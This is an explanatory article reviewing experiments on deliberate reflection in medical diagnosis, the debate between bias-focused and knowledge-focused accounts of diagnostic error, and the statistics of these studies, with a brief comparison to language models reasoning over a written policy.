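# Experiments on deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis, and what they suggest for AI

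## How physicians diagnose and what deliberate reflection asks of them

Deliberate reflection is a procedure for checking a medical diagnosis. The physician writes down a first diagnosis, lists the findings that support it and those that contradict it, does the same for other possible diseases, and then decides. Physician Sílvia Mamede and psychologist Henk Schmidt, both of Erasmus University Rotterdam, designed the procedure. They and other researchers have tested it in experiments since 2008.

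Researchers studied deliberate reflection because they wanted to reduce diagnostic errors. Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, cite a study of American hospitals in which flawed thinking contributed to 74% of the diagnostic errors in internal medicine. They believed the usual cause was poor reasoning by doctors who knew enough to solve the case. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed routine for reconsidering a diagnosis corrects such errors. Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, found 31 empirical studies on reflection and diagnostic reasoning. Reflection improved diagnoses in some of these studies and had no advantage over a quick answer in others.

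Developers of language models now face a similar question. Some write a policy for how their model should behave and train the model to reason over it before answering; OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. This reasoning takes time and computation, and it may not improve every reply. Medical researchers have spent almost twenty years measuring when an explicit check does better than a practised first response. They had the advantage of cases with a known right answer, which a conversation with a distressed person seldom has.

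### Recognition first, then checking

Physicians form their first ideas about a patient within minutes. In *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) had 18 family physicians and 19 general internists see simulated patients, and studied 62 of these encounters. The physicians consistently formed several hypotheses early and used them to guide their questions. Such early guesses are often right. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) covers 119 primary care encounters. The patient's main complaint was enough to produce the correct hypothesis in 78% of them, and the history produced it in another 16%. Physical examination and urgent laboratory tests added few correct hypotheses and were more useful for eliminating wrong ones.

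Psychologists call this pattern, in which physicians guess early and then test the guess, the hypothetico-deductive method. Researchers in the 1970s hoped that it explained expertise and that they could teach it to students. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) recounts that students already reasoned this way, but experts had better hypotheses. Success on one case also did not predict success on the next, even within a single specialty. Researchers therefore turned from studying the reasoning process to studying what physicians know and how they store it in memory.

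One proposed form is the illness script, a mental scenario of the conditions under which a disease arises, the course it takes, and the signs and symptoms it produces. Scripts become richer as a physician sees more patients, and they range from the general picture of a disease to the memory of one person who had it. When a few findings match a script, the disease comes to mind, along with an idea of what else to look for. The match can be very fast. Schmidt and Mamede mention radiologists who detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after a fifth of a second. It can also go wrong. In another experiment, an earlier case swayed physicians though the two patients shared only an irrelevant detail, such as an occupation.

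Physicians reason intuitively when they quickly recognize a case by its likeness to known diseases or past patients; papers also call this non-analytical, Type 1 or System 1 reasoning. They reason analytically (also called reflective, Type 2 or System 2 reasoning) when they slowly and consciously weigh the findings. Ordinary diagnosis involves both, the first to produce a hypothesis and the second to verify it, but the verification is optional. According to the "heuristic-analytic" theory, on which Mamede and Schmidt draw in their 2017 review, people tend to build one mental model of a problem at a time and to keep it if it seems plausible enough. Psychologists have found that analytical reasoning is more likely to intervene when people have enough time and when they are given strong, detailed instructions that require deduction. Experimenters provide both when they ask physicians to reflect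 deliberately.

Mamede and colleagues give an example of how an unchecked first impression can mislead a physician. A patient with an overactive thyroid complains mainly of muscle weakness and has a history of taking pravastatin, a cholesterol drug. Drugs of this class can damage muscle, so the physician immediately suspects that side effect. The physician has recognized a pattern in the usual way and has no sense that the drug is irrelevant here. Reviewing the other findings more slowly might bring the thyroid to mind, provided the physician knows what thyroid disease looks like.

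### From reflective practice to a procedure

The idea of reflection came to medicine from philosophy and the study of the professions. In *How We Think* (1933), the philosopher John Dewey described reflection as the careful examination of a belief and the grounds for it, prompted by doubt or perplexity. Donald Schön applied the idea to professional work in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). In his account, professionals use tacit knowledge to solve routine problems until something doesn't fit. A reflective practitioner notices the misfit, suspends judgement, and looks for discrepancies between what their first explanation led them to expect and what they find.

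Mamede and Schmidt first tried to find out what this looks like among doctors. For *The structure of reflective practice in medicine* (2004) they gave primary care doctors a questionnaire about their habits, for instance whether they take time to think about a patient who has left the consulting room. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of answers which tend to rise and fall together. Five groups emerged:

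- *Deliberate induction*: looking for explanations beyond the one that came to mind first.
- *Deliberate deduction*: working out which signs and symptoms each explanation would lead one to expect.
- *Testing*: comparing those predictions with the data of the case.
- *Openness to reflection*: tolerating uncertainty and being willing to go on thinking about a hard problem.
- *Meta-reasoning*: examining one's own thinking and assumptions.

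The five components described doctors, and nobody had a method yet. In *Diagnostic errors and reflective practice in medicine*, Mamede, Schmidt and Rikers (2007) wrote that the components overlap, that some of the reflection happens after the event, and that they do not form a step-by-step strategy. They also wrote that the claim that reflective doctors make fewer errors was a conjecture, still without empirical evidence.

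The procedure came from the first three components. Mamede and Schmidt (2023) explain in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* that they wanted an instrument physicians could use fairly easily while diagnosing. Physicians can be asked to do induction, deduction and testing on paper, but openness is an attitude, and it is hard to see how an instruction sheet could produce it. For Dewey and Schön, reflection begins when the thinker feels that something is wrong, but in most of the experiments the researcher decides which cases the physician will reflect on.

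### The steps, and one case worked through

The instructions run as follows:

1. Read the case and write down a diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if the diagnosis were correct, but are not.
5. Suppose that the first diagnosis is wrong. Write down an alternative and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. Do the same for any further alternative worth considering.
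7. Rank all the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

Mamede and Schmidt illustrate the steps with a previously healthy 48-year-old man who comes to the emergency department after a sudden attack of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness. It began while he was climbing the stairs at home. He has had two similar attacks in the past month, both during physical work, and each went away within hours with rest alone. He smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years and stopped three years ago. He has no history of allergy, and his father died of a heart attack at 60. On examination he is in respiratory distress, breathing 20 times a minute, with wheezes and coarse rattling sounds (rhonchi) in both lungs. His blood oxygen is low during the attack and much higher afterward. The chest X-ray is clear, and the electrocardiogram (ECG) shows only non-specific changes.

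A fourth-year medical student considered three diseases: asthma; chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that smoking often causes; and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The student's table, with some of the medical terms put into plainer words, looked like this:

| Hypothesis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent | Rank |
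|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Chest tightness, breathlessness, cough, wheezing; attacks after exercise or exposure to allergens; symptoms go away; low blood oxygen | Age at onset; no history of allergy; no family history of asthma | Use of extra muscles to breathe; prolonged breathing out | 1 |
| COPD | Attacks on exercise; onset in middle age; long-time smoker; breathlessness; rhonchi and wheezing; low blood oxygen | Breathlessness and cough come in episodes | Sputum; chronic cough; acid blood from poor breathing; weak breath sounds | 3 |
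| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness; wheezing; chest tightness; ECG; smoker | Tightness instead of sharp pain on breathing; normal breathing rate; normal neck veins; clear X-ray | Rapid breathing; coughing up blood; risk factors for a clot in a deep vein, such as immobility | 2 |

Breathlessness and wheezing count in favour of all three diseases, so they don't help to distinguish them. The man's age is more useful, because it counts against asthma and for COPD. COPD has only one finding against it but ranks last, below pulmonary embolism with four, so the ranking is not a simple count. This is presumably because a chronic lung disease without chronic cough or sputum is implausible. The student also counts "no family history of asthma" against asthma, which is questionable because the only family information in the case is the father's death.

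The student finally chooses asthma, the first hypothesis in the table. Mamede and Schmidt use the case to illustrate the method and give no confirmed diagnosis, so readers cannot tell whether the student was right.

### How the experiments work

To measure accuracy, researchers need cases whose correct diagnosis they know. They use vignettes, which are written cases that give the physician all the findings at once and are often based on real patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, also had two general practitioners who did not know the intended diagnosis solve each case. If either of them missed it, they discussed and adjusted the text until they agreed. Vignettes don't test how well physicians gather findings, which they have to do in a clinic.

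A case is routine if physicians at a given level of training usually diagnose it correctly, and complex if they often get it wrong. The same case may therefore be routine for a resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training) and complex for a student. Researchers commonly sort their cases by how accurately participants in earlier studies diagnosed them.

The standard comparison is between an instruction to diagnose quickly and an instruction to reflect. In 2012, Mamede and colleagues analysed data from an experiment in which 34 residents and 50 fourth-year students diagnosed 12 vignettes, four of them fast and four with reflection. The analysis left out the other four, which belonged to a third condition. For the fast cases, the researchers asked for an accurate diagnosis as quickly as possible. To discourage analysis, they added a word puzzle after each of these cases and warned participants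 that they would have time for it only if they diagnosed quickly. The researchers allotted eight minutes to every case, including any puzzle. This made the total time per case equal, but not the time spent thinking about the patient, which they did not record.

This was a within-subject design, in which every participant works under every condition. Its strength is that each person serves as their own control, so a brilliant resident raises the average of both conditions and the comparison stays fair. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used such a design for residents and lists the reduced variance among its strengths. The risk is that someone who has just reflected on one case keeps reflecting on the next, which is meant to be diagnosed quickly. Mamede and colleagues varied the order of conditions between participants, which spreads this carry-over across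 the conditions but doesn't remove it.

In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one condition. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, showed 61 final-year students in Brazil the same 12 images of skin lesions. For each image, all the students had 30 seconds to make a first diagnosis. Then 33 of them reflected on the lesion for three and a half minutes while the other 28 searched a crossword for unrelated medical terms, and everyone gave a final diagnosis. This design prevents effects from carrying over between conditions, but the two groups may differ from the start. That risk is slightly higher than usual in this study because the researchers assigned whole clinical rotations alternately to the two groups instead of randomising individual students.

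The way a study scores diagnoses can affect its results. Kuhn and colleagues had two general practitioners independently score each final diagnosis as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly correct) or 0 (incorrect), and the two agreed closely. Costa Filho and colleagues gave only 1 or 0. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* scored the same answers in three ways: by the first hypothesis alone, by the final diagnosis, and by a lenient rule that accepted the right disease anywhere among the alternatives. The lenient rule credits a participant who wrote down the right disease and then rejected it, and any procedure that asks for more alternatives will look better under it.

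### Interaction effects and effect sizes

Much of the argument over deliberate reflection turns on whether its benefit depends on the difficulty of the case. Suppose that a group of residents diagnoses routine and complex cases, some fast and some with reflection, and that their average accuracy comes out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Fast | Reflection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
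| Routine cases | 82% | 78% | −4 |
| Complex cases | 40% | 52% | +12 |

Averaged over both kinds of case, reflection adds (−4 + 12) / 2 = 4 percentage points. This average is the main effect of reflection, and in a small study chance alone could easily produce it. The interaction effect is the difference between reflection's effects on the two kinds of case, 12 − (−4) = 16 points, and it measures how much the effect of reflection changes with complexity. A study can detect the interaction without finding a significant main effect. *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) reported this result in 42 Brazilian residents.

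To show that reflection helps more on complex cases than on routine ones, a study has to test the difference between the two effects (the interaction), because testing each effect separately isn't enough. Suppose reflection adds 12 points on complex cases, which is just statistically significant, and 9 points on routine cases, which just misses significance. The two effects differ by only 3 points, and that difference may well be noise.

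Percentage points are also hard to compare across studies, because each study uses different cases and scoring. Researchers therefore convert the difference between two group means into an effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores on the complex cases have a standard deviation of 24 points, a gain of 12 points is an effect size of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 40, the same gain is an effect size of 0.3. Small samples slightly exaggerate the effect size, and Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. The correction reduces 0.5 to 0.49 for two groups of 20 and to 0.45 for two groups of five. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

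## The case that structured reflection corrects errors in hard cases

Mamede and Schmidt think that intuitive reasoning is good enough for most patients. When a common disease presents in a typical way, the first diagnosis is usually right and reflection has little to correct. Reflection helps when the presentation is unusual, or when something irrelevant has led the physician towards the wrong disease. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledged in 2023 that most of the evidence for this view comes from their own research programme.

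Proponents of structured reflection mainly argue that physicians can often correct their own errors. In several experiments, residents diagnosed a vignette quickly, then went through it again with the reflection instructions and did better on average. They had received no new information about the patient or the disease, so Mamede and colleagues took the improvement as evidence that the residents already had the knowledge they needed. Mamede and Schmidt tentatively suggest that reflection may help because physicians reread the findings with a different disease in mind each time they consider a new hypothesis. A detail that seemed unimportant may then fit, and may bring another disease to mind.

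If the explanation is right, reflection can't supply knowledge that a physician lacks, so it should fail on cases far beyond the physician's training. It should also add little where quick diagnoses are already almost all correct. Mamede and Schmidt reported both patterns in their 2017 review. But difficulty depends on the physician as well as the case, so a defender of the theory can always explain a negative result by saying the cases were too easy or too hard for the participants. This is less of a problem for the early experiments, because the researchers had classified the cases by difficulty in advance.

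In their review, Mamede and Schmidt also try to explain why some researchers found no benefit. Of the 31 empirical studies they reviewed, 16 asked participants to check a diagnosis they had already made. The clearest gains came from the 13 of these that gave specific instructions for the check. Four studies asked for analysis before any diagnosis. In some of them, students listed the relevant features of an electrocardiogram before naming a disease. They were no more accurate than students who relied on similarity to earlier examples, and they listed more features that pointed to wrong diagnoses. Mamede and Schmidt infer that findings are hard to interpret without a hypothesis to test them against. They also think physicians have to go back to the evidence. In an experiment with a heart and lung simulator, checking the diagnosis helped only when physicians could examine the simulator again.

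This is a plausible account of the conflicting results, but Mamede and Schmidt reached it by sorting studies whose results were already known. It also doesn't show whether physicians need the written steps or just a second look at the case.

### Simple and complex cases

The claim that reflection helps on complex cases but not on simple ones rests mainly on two experiments. In the first, which Mamede and colleagues published in 2008, 42 internal medicine residents at hospitals in two states of northeastern Brazil each diagnosed 16 vignettes, some simple and some complex. Each resident was instructed to rely on pattern recognition for some vignettes of each kind and to reflect on the others.

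Residents were less accurate on the complex cases, as the researchers intended. Reflection had no significant effect overall, but its effect differed significantly between simple and complex cases (F(1,41) = 4.48, P < 0.05). It improved diagnoses of complex cases and made no difference to simple ones.

The F value also indicates how firm this result is. For each resident, we can subtract the gain from reflection on simple cases from the gain on complex cases. In a design like this one, dividing the average of those 42 differences by its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) and squaring the result gives F. The average was therefore √4.48, or about 2.12, standard errors above zero, for a P value of about 0.04. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.02 standard errors to either side, so it runs from just above zero to almost twice the observed difference. The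 experiment is reasonable evidence that reflection helps more on complex cases, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

In their 2017 review, Mamede and Schmidt put the gain on complex cases at close to 40% or higher in this experiment and its follow-up. They probably mean a relative gain. For example, a rise from 30% to 42% of cases diagnosed correctly is a gain of 12 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms.

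In a follow-up in Rotterdam, *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making*, Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) had doctors and medical students diagnose routine and complex cases in three ways: immediately, after conscious thought, or after a delay in which they did not attend to the case. The third condition tested a then-recent proposal in psychology that people decide complex matters better after they stop thinking about them for a while. On complex cases, conscious thought helped the doctors but not the students. The way the doctors reasoned made no difference on routine cases.

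The pattern reappeared among doctors in another country, which is encouraging, but the researchers took the cases from earlier studies, including the Brazilian one. An F test like the one above treats the residents as a sample from a larger population but the cases as fixed. A few complex cases in which reflection happened to work well could produce the interaction in both experiments, and testing more residents on the same cases would not reveal the problem.

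Mamede and Schmidt also cite an experiment in which researchers prompted reflection by telling participants that the upcoming cases were extremely complex. Accuracy was 27% higher than with intuitive reasoning. This supports the general claim that more thought can help, but the participants did not follow the deliberate reflection procedure.

### Misleading details within a case

In 2012 Mamede and colleagues returned to the Rotterdam data to look for a reason physicians misdiagnose complex cases. They suspected salient distracting features, which are details that strongly suggest one disease but are unrelated to the patient's present problem. An example is the cholesterol drug taken by the patient with an overactive thyroid.

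Five internists, each with more than 15 years of clinical experience, judged the diagnoses without knowing which instructions had produced them. In a case of acute alcoholic pancreatitis, for example, they classed cholangitis (an infection of the bile ducts) as plausible though incorrect, and peptic ulcer as entirely incorrect. They also listed the distracting features in each vignette and the wrong diagnoses these could trigger. Working separately, they agreed on 82% of these, and settled the rest by discussion.

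The 34 residents made 136 diagnoses in each condition:

| Diagnosis | Fast | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 (43%) | 71 (52%) |
| Plausible though incorrect | 25 (18%) | 29 (21%) |
| Entirely incorrect, triggered by a distracting feature | 29 (21%) | 16 (12%) |
| Entirely incorrect for other reasons | 24 (18%) | 20 (15%) |

With reflection, residents made 13 more correct diagnoses (P = 0.03) and 13 fewer errors triggered by distracting features (P = 0.02). Chance could explain the other two differences. Each resident diagnosed different cases in the two conditions, so the experiment didn't record anyone correcting a particular error. Even with reflection, almost half of the diagnoses were not correct.

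This comparison has an advantage over most of the later ones because the order of conditions varied, so the reflection cases did not always come last. Its weakness is that the internists identified the distracting features after the experiment. The researchers acknowledged that they would need to manipulate such features to show that the features cause errors.

In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2013) gave 72 internal medicine residents 12 cases, six simple and six complex. Each case had three versions, one without a distracting feature, one with the feature near the beginning, and one with it near the end. Residents correctly diagnosed 43% of the complex cases without a distracting feature, 18% when the feature came early, and 36% when it came late. The researchers found no significant harm from late features. The effect also depended on complexity, with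 early features causing errors in the complex cases.

The effect of position is consistent with the idea that physicians form a hypothesis early and interpret the rest of the case to fit it. The drop from 43% to 18% is much larger than any change that reflection produced in these studies. But because the experiment compared versions of a case rather than ways of reasoning, it confirmed only that distracting features cause errors. The evidence that reflection protects against them still comes from the 2012 analysis.

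### A disease that comes to mind too easily

In three other experiments, researchers introduced something that might mislead residents, measured the accuracy of their quick diagnoses, and then had them reflect on the same cases.

The best known of them appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*. It concerned availability bias, which is the tendency to overrate a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. For *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and her colleagues recruited 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. The experiment had three phases:

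1. Residents read six cases that came with a diagnosis and judged how accurate the diagnosis was.
2. They diagnosed eight new cases as quickly and accurately as they could. Four of these looked like cases from the first phase but had a different diagnosis.
3. They diagnosed the four look-alike cases again, this time with the reflection procedure.

The table shows the average number of correct diagnoses out of four, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

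| | Other cases, fast | Look-alike cases, fast | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents | 2.19 (1.73–2.66) | 1.55 (1.15–1.96) | 2.03 (1.49–2.57) |
| First-year residents | 1.42 (0.92–1.92) | 2.03 (1.55–2.51) | 2.31 (1.89–2.73) |

The second-years did worse on the look-alike cases than on the others (P = 0.03), as one would expect if the earlier cases had biased them. Their wrong answers also suggest bias, since they wrongly gave the diagnosis from the first phase an average of 1.44 times when they had seen a similar case and 0.72 times when they hadn't (P = 0.04). One earlier case of a disease was enough to cause this bias, according to the researchers' paper as quoted in Health Imaging's *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy*. After reflecting, the second-years regained 0.48 of the 0.64 points they had lost, or three quarters.

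The first-years showed the opposite pattern, doing better on the look-alike cases than on the others (P = 0.046). The researchers propose that availability bias depends on expertise, because doctors rely more on recognition as they gain experience. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* quotes them as suggesting that physicians with many years of practice may be even more susceptible. But no such physicians took part, and one extra year of residency is a small difference in experience on which to base that conclusion.

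Expertise might explain why first-years didn't show the bias, but it doesn't obviously explain why a similar case helped them. Perhaps judging the earlier cases refreshed knowledge that second-years could already recall easily. Their improvement could also be due to chance. But the difference was about 11 of 72 look-alike diagnoses for first-years and about 12 of 72 for second-years, with similar P values, so a reader who accepts one result has little reason to dismiss the other.

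The evidence for reflection itself is stronger (P = 0.006), since both groups improved. But the first-years improved by 0.28 points even though they had shown no availability bias, so reflection must have helped them in some other way.

A second experiment used a more ordinary source of bias. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), 38 internal medicine residents each read the Wikipedia entry on one of two infections, Legionnaires' disease or Q fever. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Two superficially resembled the disease the resident had read about, two resembled the other disease, and four were fillers.

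This design isolates the bias well because each pair of look-alike cases was misleading for one group of residents and served as a comparison for the other, so the result can't simply reflect one pair being harder. Average accuracy (from 0 to 1) was 0.56 on the cases where the researchers expected bias and 0.70 on the comparison cases (P = 0.016). Residents also mistook a look-alike for the Wikipedia disease more often when they had read the entry (a mean of 0.61 such errors) than when they had not (0.29). They then reflected on the two cases where the researchers expected bias, and their accuracy rose to 0.71.

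These averages come from only 76 diagnoses, two cases for each of 38 residents, so a difference of 0.14 is equivalent to about 11 diagnoses.

In both experiments residents reflected only on the look-alike cases, so the recovery doesn't show whether reflection corrects bias specifically or improves diagnosis in general. Suppose reflection adds 0.15 to accuracy on any case of this difficulty, whether or not the physician is biased. Accuracy on the cases with expected bias would rise from 0.56 to 0.71, as it did. But if residents also reflected on the comparison cases, accuracy there would rise from 0.70 to 0.85, and the gap would be as wide as before. The residents' accuracy did return to the level they had reached on the comparison cases, but they had diagnosed those without reflection.

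Reflection also always came second, so having already read the case or having more time to think about it could have helped the residents. The researchers had chosen the cases for them as well. In an editorial on the *JAMA* experiment, Steven Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center wrote that physicians have to use reflection selectively because it takes extra time, but that the study left open how to tell when a useful shortcut has become a harmful bias.

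### Disruptive patients

The third experiment concerned patients who are aggressive, demanding, distrustful or helpless. In a 2016 interview, *Doctors Make More Mistakes When Patients Are Difficult or Disruptive*, Mamede said that doctors report meeting such patients in about 15% of outpatient consultations. Residents in the experiment reflected on every case, including those without such a patient.

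*Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?* (Schmidt, van Gog and colleagues, 2017) used six vignettes, three simple and three complex, each with a neutral and a disruptive version that shared the same medical facts. Sixty-three family practice residents diagnosed the cases quickly and then through deliberate reflection. Their average accuracy was 0.64 for neutral patients and 0.54 for disruptive ones (P = 0.017). They liked the disruptive patients less but spent about as long on them, so rushing doesn't seem to explain the errors.

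In a companion experiment, *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2016) looked for another explanation. They gave eight vignettes to 74 internal medicine residents, each of whom saw half of the patients in a disruptive version and half in a neutral one. Accuracy was again lower for the disruptive patients (0.41 against 0.51). After each diagnosis, the residents wrote down what they remembered. They recalled more of the behaviours of disruptive patients than of neutral ones (25.5% against 17.9%), but fewer of the clinical findings (29.8% against 32.5%).

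The researchers concluded that the behaviour takes up attention that the doctor needs for the clinical findings. This is plausible, although the difference in recalled findings is under three percentage points. Residents also did the recall task after diagnosing, so wrong diagnoses could have caused the poorer recall. Someone who has settled on the wrong disease may forget findings that don't fit it.

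Mamede and Schmidt wrote in 2023 that reflection corrected the errors caused by disruptive behaviour. In the experiment with family practice residents, reflection raised overall accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68 (P = 0.002), but Schmidt and colleagues found that it did so regardless of how the patient behaved. If both groups of cases gained 0.08, accuracy would rise from 0.54 to 0.62 for disruptive patients and from 0.64 to 0.72 for neutral patients. Accuracy for disruptive patients would then be close to where it had started for neutral patients, but the gap of 0.10 between the groups would remain. The *JAMA* and Wikipedia experiments could not rule out this kind of general improvement.

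The gain didn't depend on complexity either, which counts against the claim that reflection helps only on complex cases. Mamede and Schmidt could reply that reflection helps when there is room for improvement, and that these residents may have found the simple cases too hard to get nearly all of them right. But complexity did affect how much disruptive patients harmed diagnosis. By Mamede's figures, doctors made 42% more mistakes with disruptive patients than with neutral ones when the case was complex, and 6% more when it was simple.

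## The case that knowledge, not slower thinking, decides accuracy

Mamede and Schmidt's results seem to support advising physicians to slow down. Pat Croskerry of Dalhousie University in Canada has long given this advice and also urges physicians to watch for biases in their own thinking. Geoffrey Norman, Jonathan Sherbino and Sandra Monteiro of McMaster University, also in Canada, think the advice does little good. In their view, accuracy depends mainly on what physicians know about the diseases in question, and extra time can't make up for knowledge they lack.

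### Biased intuition as the cause of error

*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) sets out the theory behind the advice. Psychologists estimate, as a rule of thumb, that people spend about 95% of their time in the intuitive mode, which relies on mental shortcuts that usually work. They call a shortcut's systematic failure a bias, and have described more than a hundred. Physicians seldom notice these failures because intuition is largely unconscious, but they can override a first impression with analytical reasoning.

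Croskerry and colleagues describe a 55-year-old man who comes to a walk-in clinic with constipation just before closing at the end of a busy day. He also has pain in his lower back and tingling in his legs. The physician examines him briefly and prescribes a stronger laxative. That night the man finds he can't urinate and goes to an emergency department. The doctor there suspects cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine, and a scan confirms it. Surgeons operate at once and he recovers.

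Croskerry and colleagues believe the first physician accepted the patient's own account of the problem and stopped looking too soon, perhaps because of fatigue. They concede that nobody can tell from the description whether the physician was reasoning intuitively. The description also fits a physician who had forgotten, or never learned, that constipation with back pain and tingling legs can point to the spine.

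Their companion article, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), lists remedies, including courses on bias, planned pauses during surgery, and deliberate reflection. Some remedies make an error harder to commit, such as removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards. Croskerry and colleagues acknowledge that the support for these remedies ranges from experiments to opinion.

The claim that bias causes more errors than ignorance does comes largely from reviews of past mistakes, in which reviewers' judgements about causes are unreliable. In a well-known review of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals, the reviewers attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis looked for biases in written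 scenarios. They agreed with one another no more often than chance, and they found twice as many biases when a scenario's last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong.

Reviewers can also mistake ignorance for bias. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) discusses a physician who wrongly diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient had a high but stable white blood cell count caused by a bone marrow disease. The reviewers decided that the physician had given the count too much weight. But perhaps the physician didn't know that the marrow disease could cause such a count, and so had no reason to give it less weight.

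Physicians still learn the bias view in training. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for first-year emergency medicine residents, Ginsburg (2025) attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge. A 2026 guide for medical teachers, *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, takes the same position.

### What each view predicts

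In 2017 Norman, Monteiro and Sherbino reviewed the evidence together with three colleagues, two of whom were Mamede and Schmidt. They derived contrasting predictions from the two explanations of error:

| | If biases cause the errors | If gaps in knowledge cause the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | More knowledge and experience make no difference to errors | More experience leads to fewer errors |
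| Time pressure and distraction | Errors increase, because physicians have less capacity for analysis | Accuracy barely changes, to the extent that experts rely on recognition |
| Correction | Physicians correct errors by learning to recognise a bias and then reasoning analytically | Physicians correct errors by applying specific knowledge |

Senior residents and practising physicians usually make fewer errors than junior residents, as the knowledge view predicts. Yet in most studies of practising physicians, accuracy declines slightly with age. In a comparison with residents, family physicians were worse at gathering and interpreting data but came up with better hypotheses and made more accurate diagnoses overall, which suggests that experience helps physicians generate hypotheses.

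The prediction about experience is a little unfair to Croskerry, however. He and his colleagues wrote in 2013 that physicians can replace an intuitive answer only if they have already learned an alternative and remember it, so they would also expect knowledge to reduce errors. Time pressure and correction are better tests because the two views lead to different recommendations about them.

The 2017 review cites three comparisons of instructions to be fast with instructions to be careful, one of them with 393 clinicians. None found a difference in accuracy. *Diagnostic Reasoning*, on the Canadian medical education blog ICE Blog, describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted physicians during a diagnosis with unrelated medical trivia and overhead pages. The interruptions also had no effect on accuracy.

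The exception is an experiment in which novices made more errors under time pressure. The researchers repeatedly told them they were falling behind, so anxiety may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that accuracy falls once people work fast enough. The experiments that found no effect show only that physicians can work somewhat faster than usual without making more errors.

### Telling residents to take their time

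The best known of the three comparisons is a trial by Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*. They tested second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. All the residents had volunteered after taking one part of the national licensing examination. Each diagnosed 20 internal medicine cases on a computer. In 2010 the researchers told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes. In 2011 they told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective.

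| | Told to be quick | Told to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 96 | 108 |
| Average time per case | 69 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Correct diagnoses | 44.5% | 45.0% |

The residents followed the instructions, since the careful group took 29% longer. But that group was only half a percentage point more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial could have missed a small benefit from reflection. If residents' scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 4 points to either side of 0.5. This would rule out a benefit as large as the one in Mamede and colleagues' 2012 analysis, where residents' accuracy was almost 10 percentage points higher with reflection, but it would not rule out a benefit of 3 points.

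The researchers compared cohorts from different years instead of randomising residents between the two instructions. The 2011 residents may therefore have been weaker, which could have hidden a benefit from being careful. Licensing examination scores would reveal a large difference in ability, but not other differences, such as how hard the volunteers tried. There is no particular reason to think the cohorts differed much, but the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size.

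Residents missed more than half of the cases, so Mamede and Schmidt can't explain the result by saying that the cases were too easy. A better reply is that the careful group was told to reflect but given no procedure for doing so. Nobody asked these residents to write down the findings against their diagnosis or to suppose that it was wrong, and they spent only 20 more seconds on each case. The students who reflected on skin lesions in Costa Filho and colleagues' experiment had three and a half minutes for each image. Norman and colleagues themselves concluded only that simply encouraging physicians to slow down is not enough.

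Croskerry, Petrie and colleagues (2014) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, arguing that speed alone does not distinguish intuitive from analytical reasoning. They thought it mattered more whether the patient's symptoms were typical of the disease, and they worried that experiments of this kind are too artificial. They have a point about speed. A resident can do a fair amount of analysis in 69 seconds, so the trial probably compared two mixtures of intuition and analysis. But the same argument weakens the advice to slow down, since a physician can spend the extra time going over the same wrong idea.

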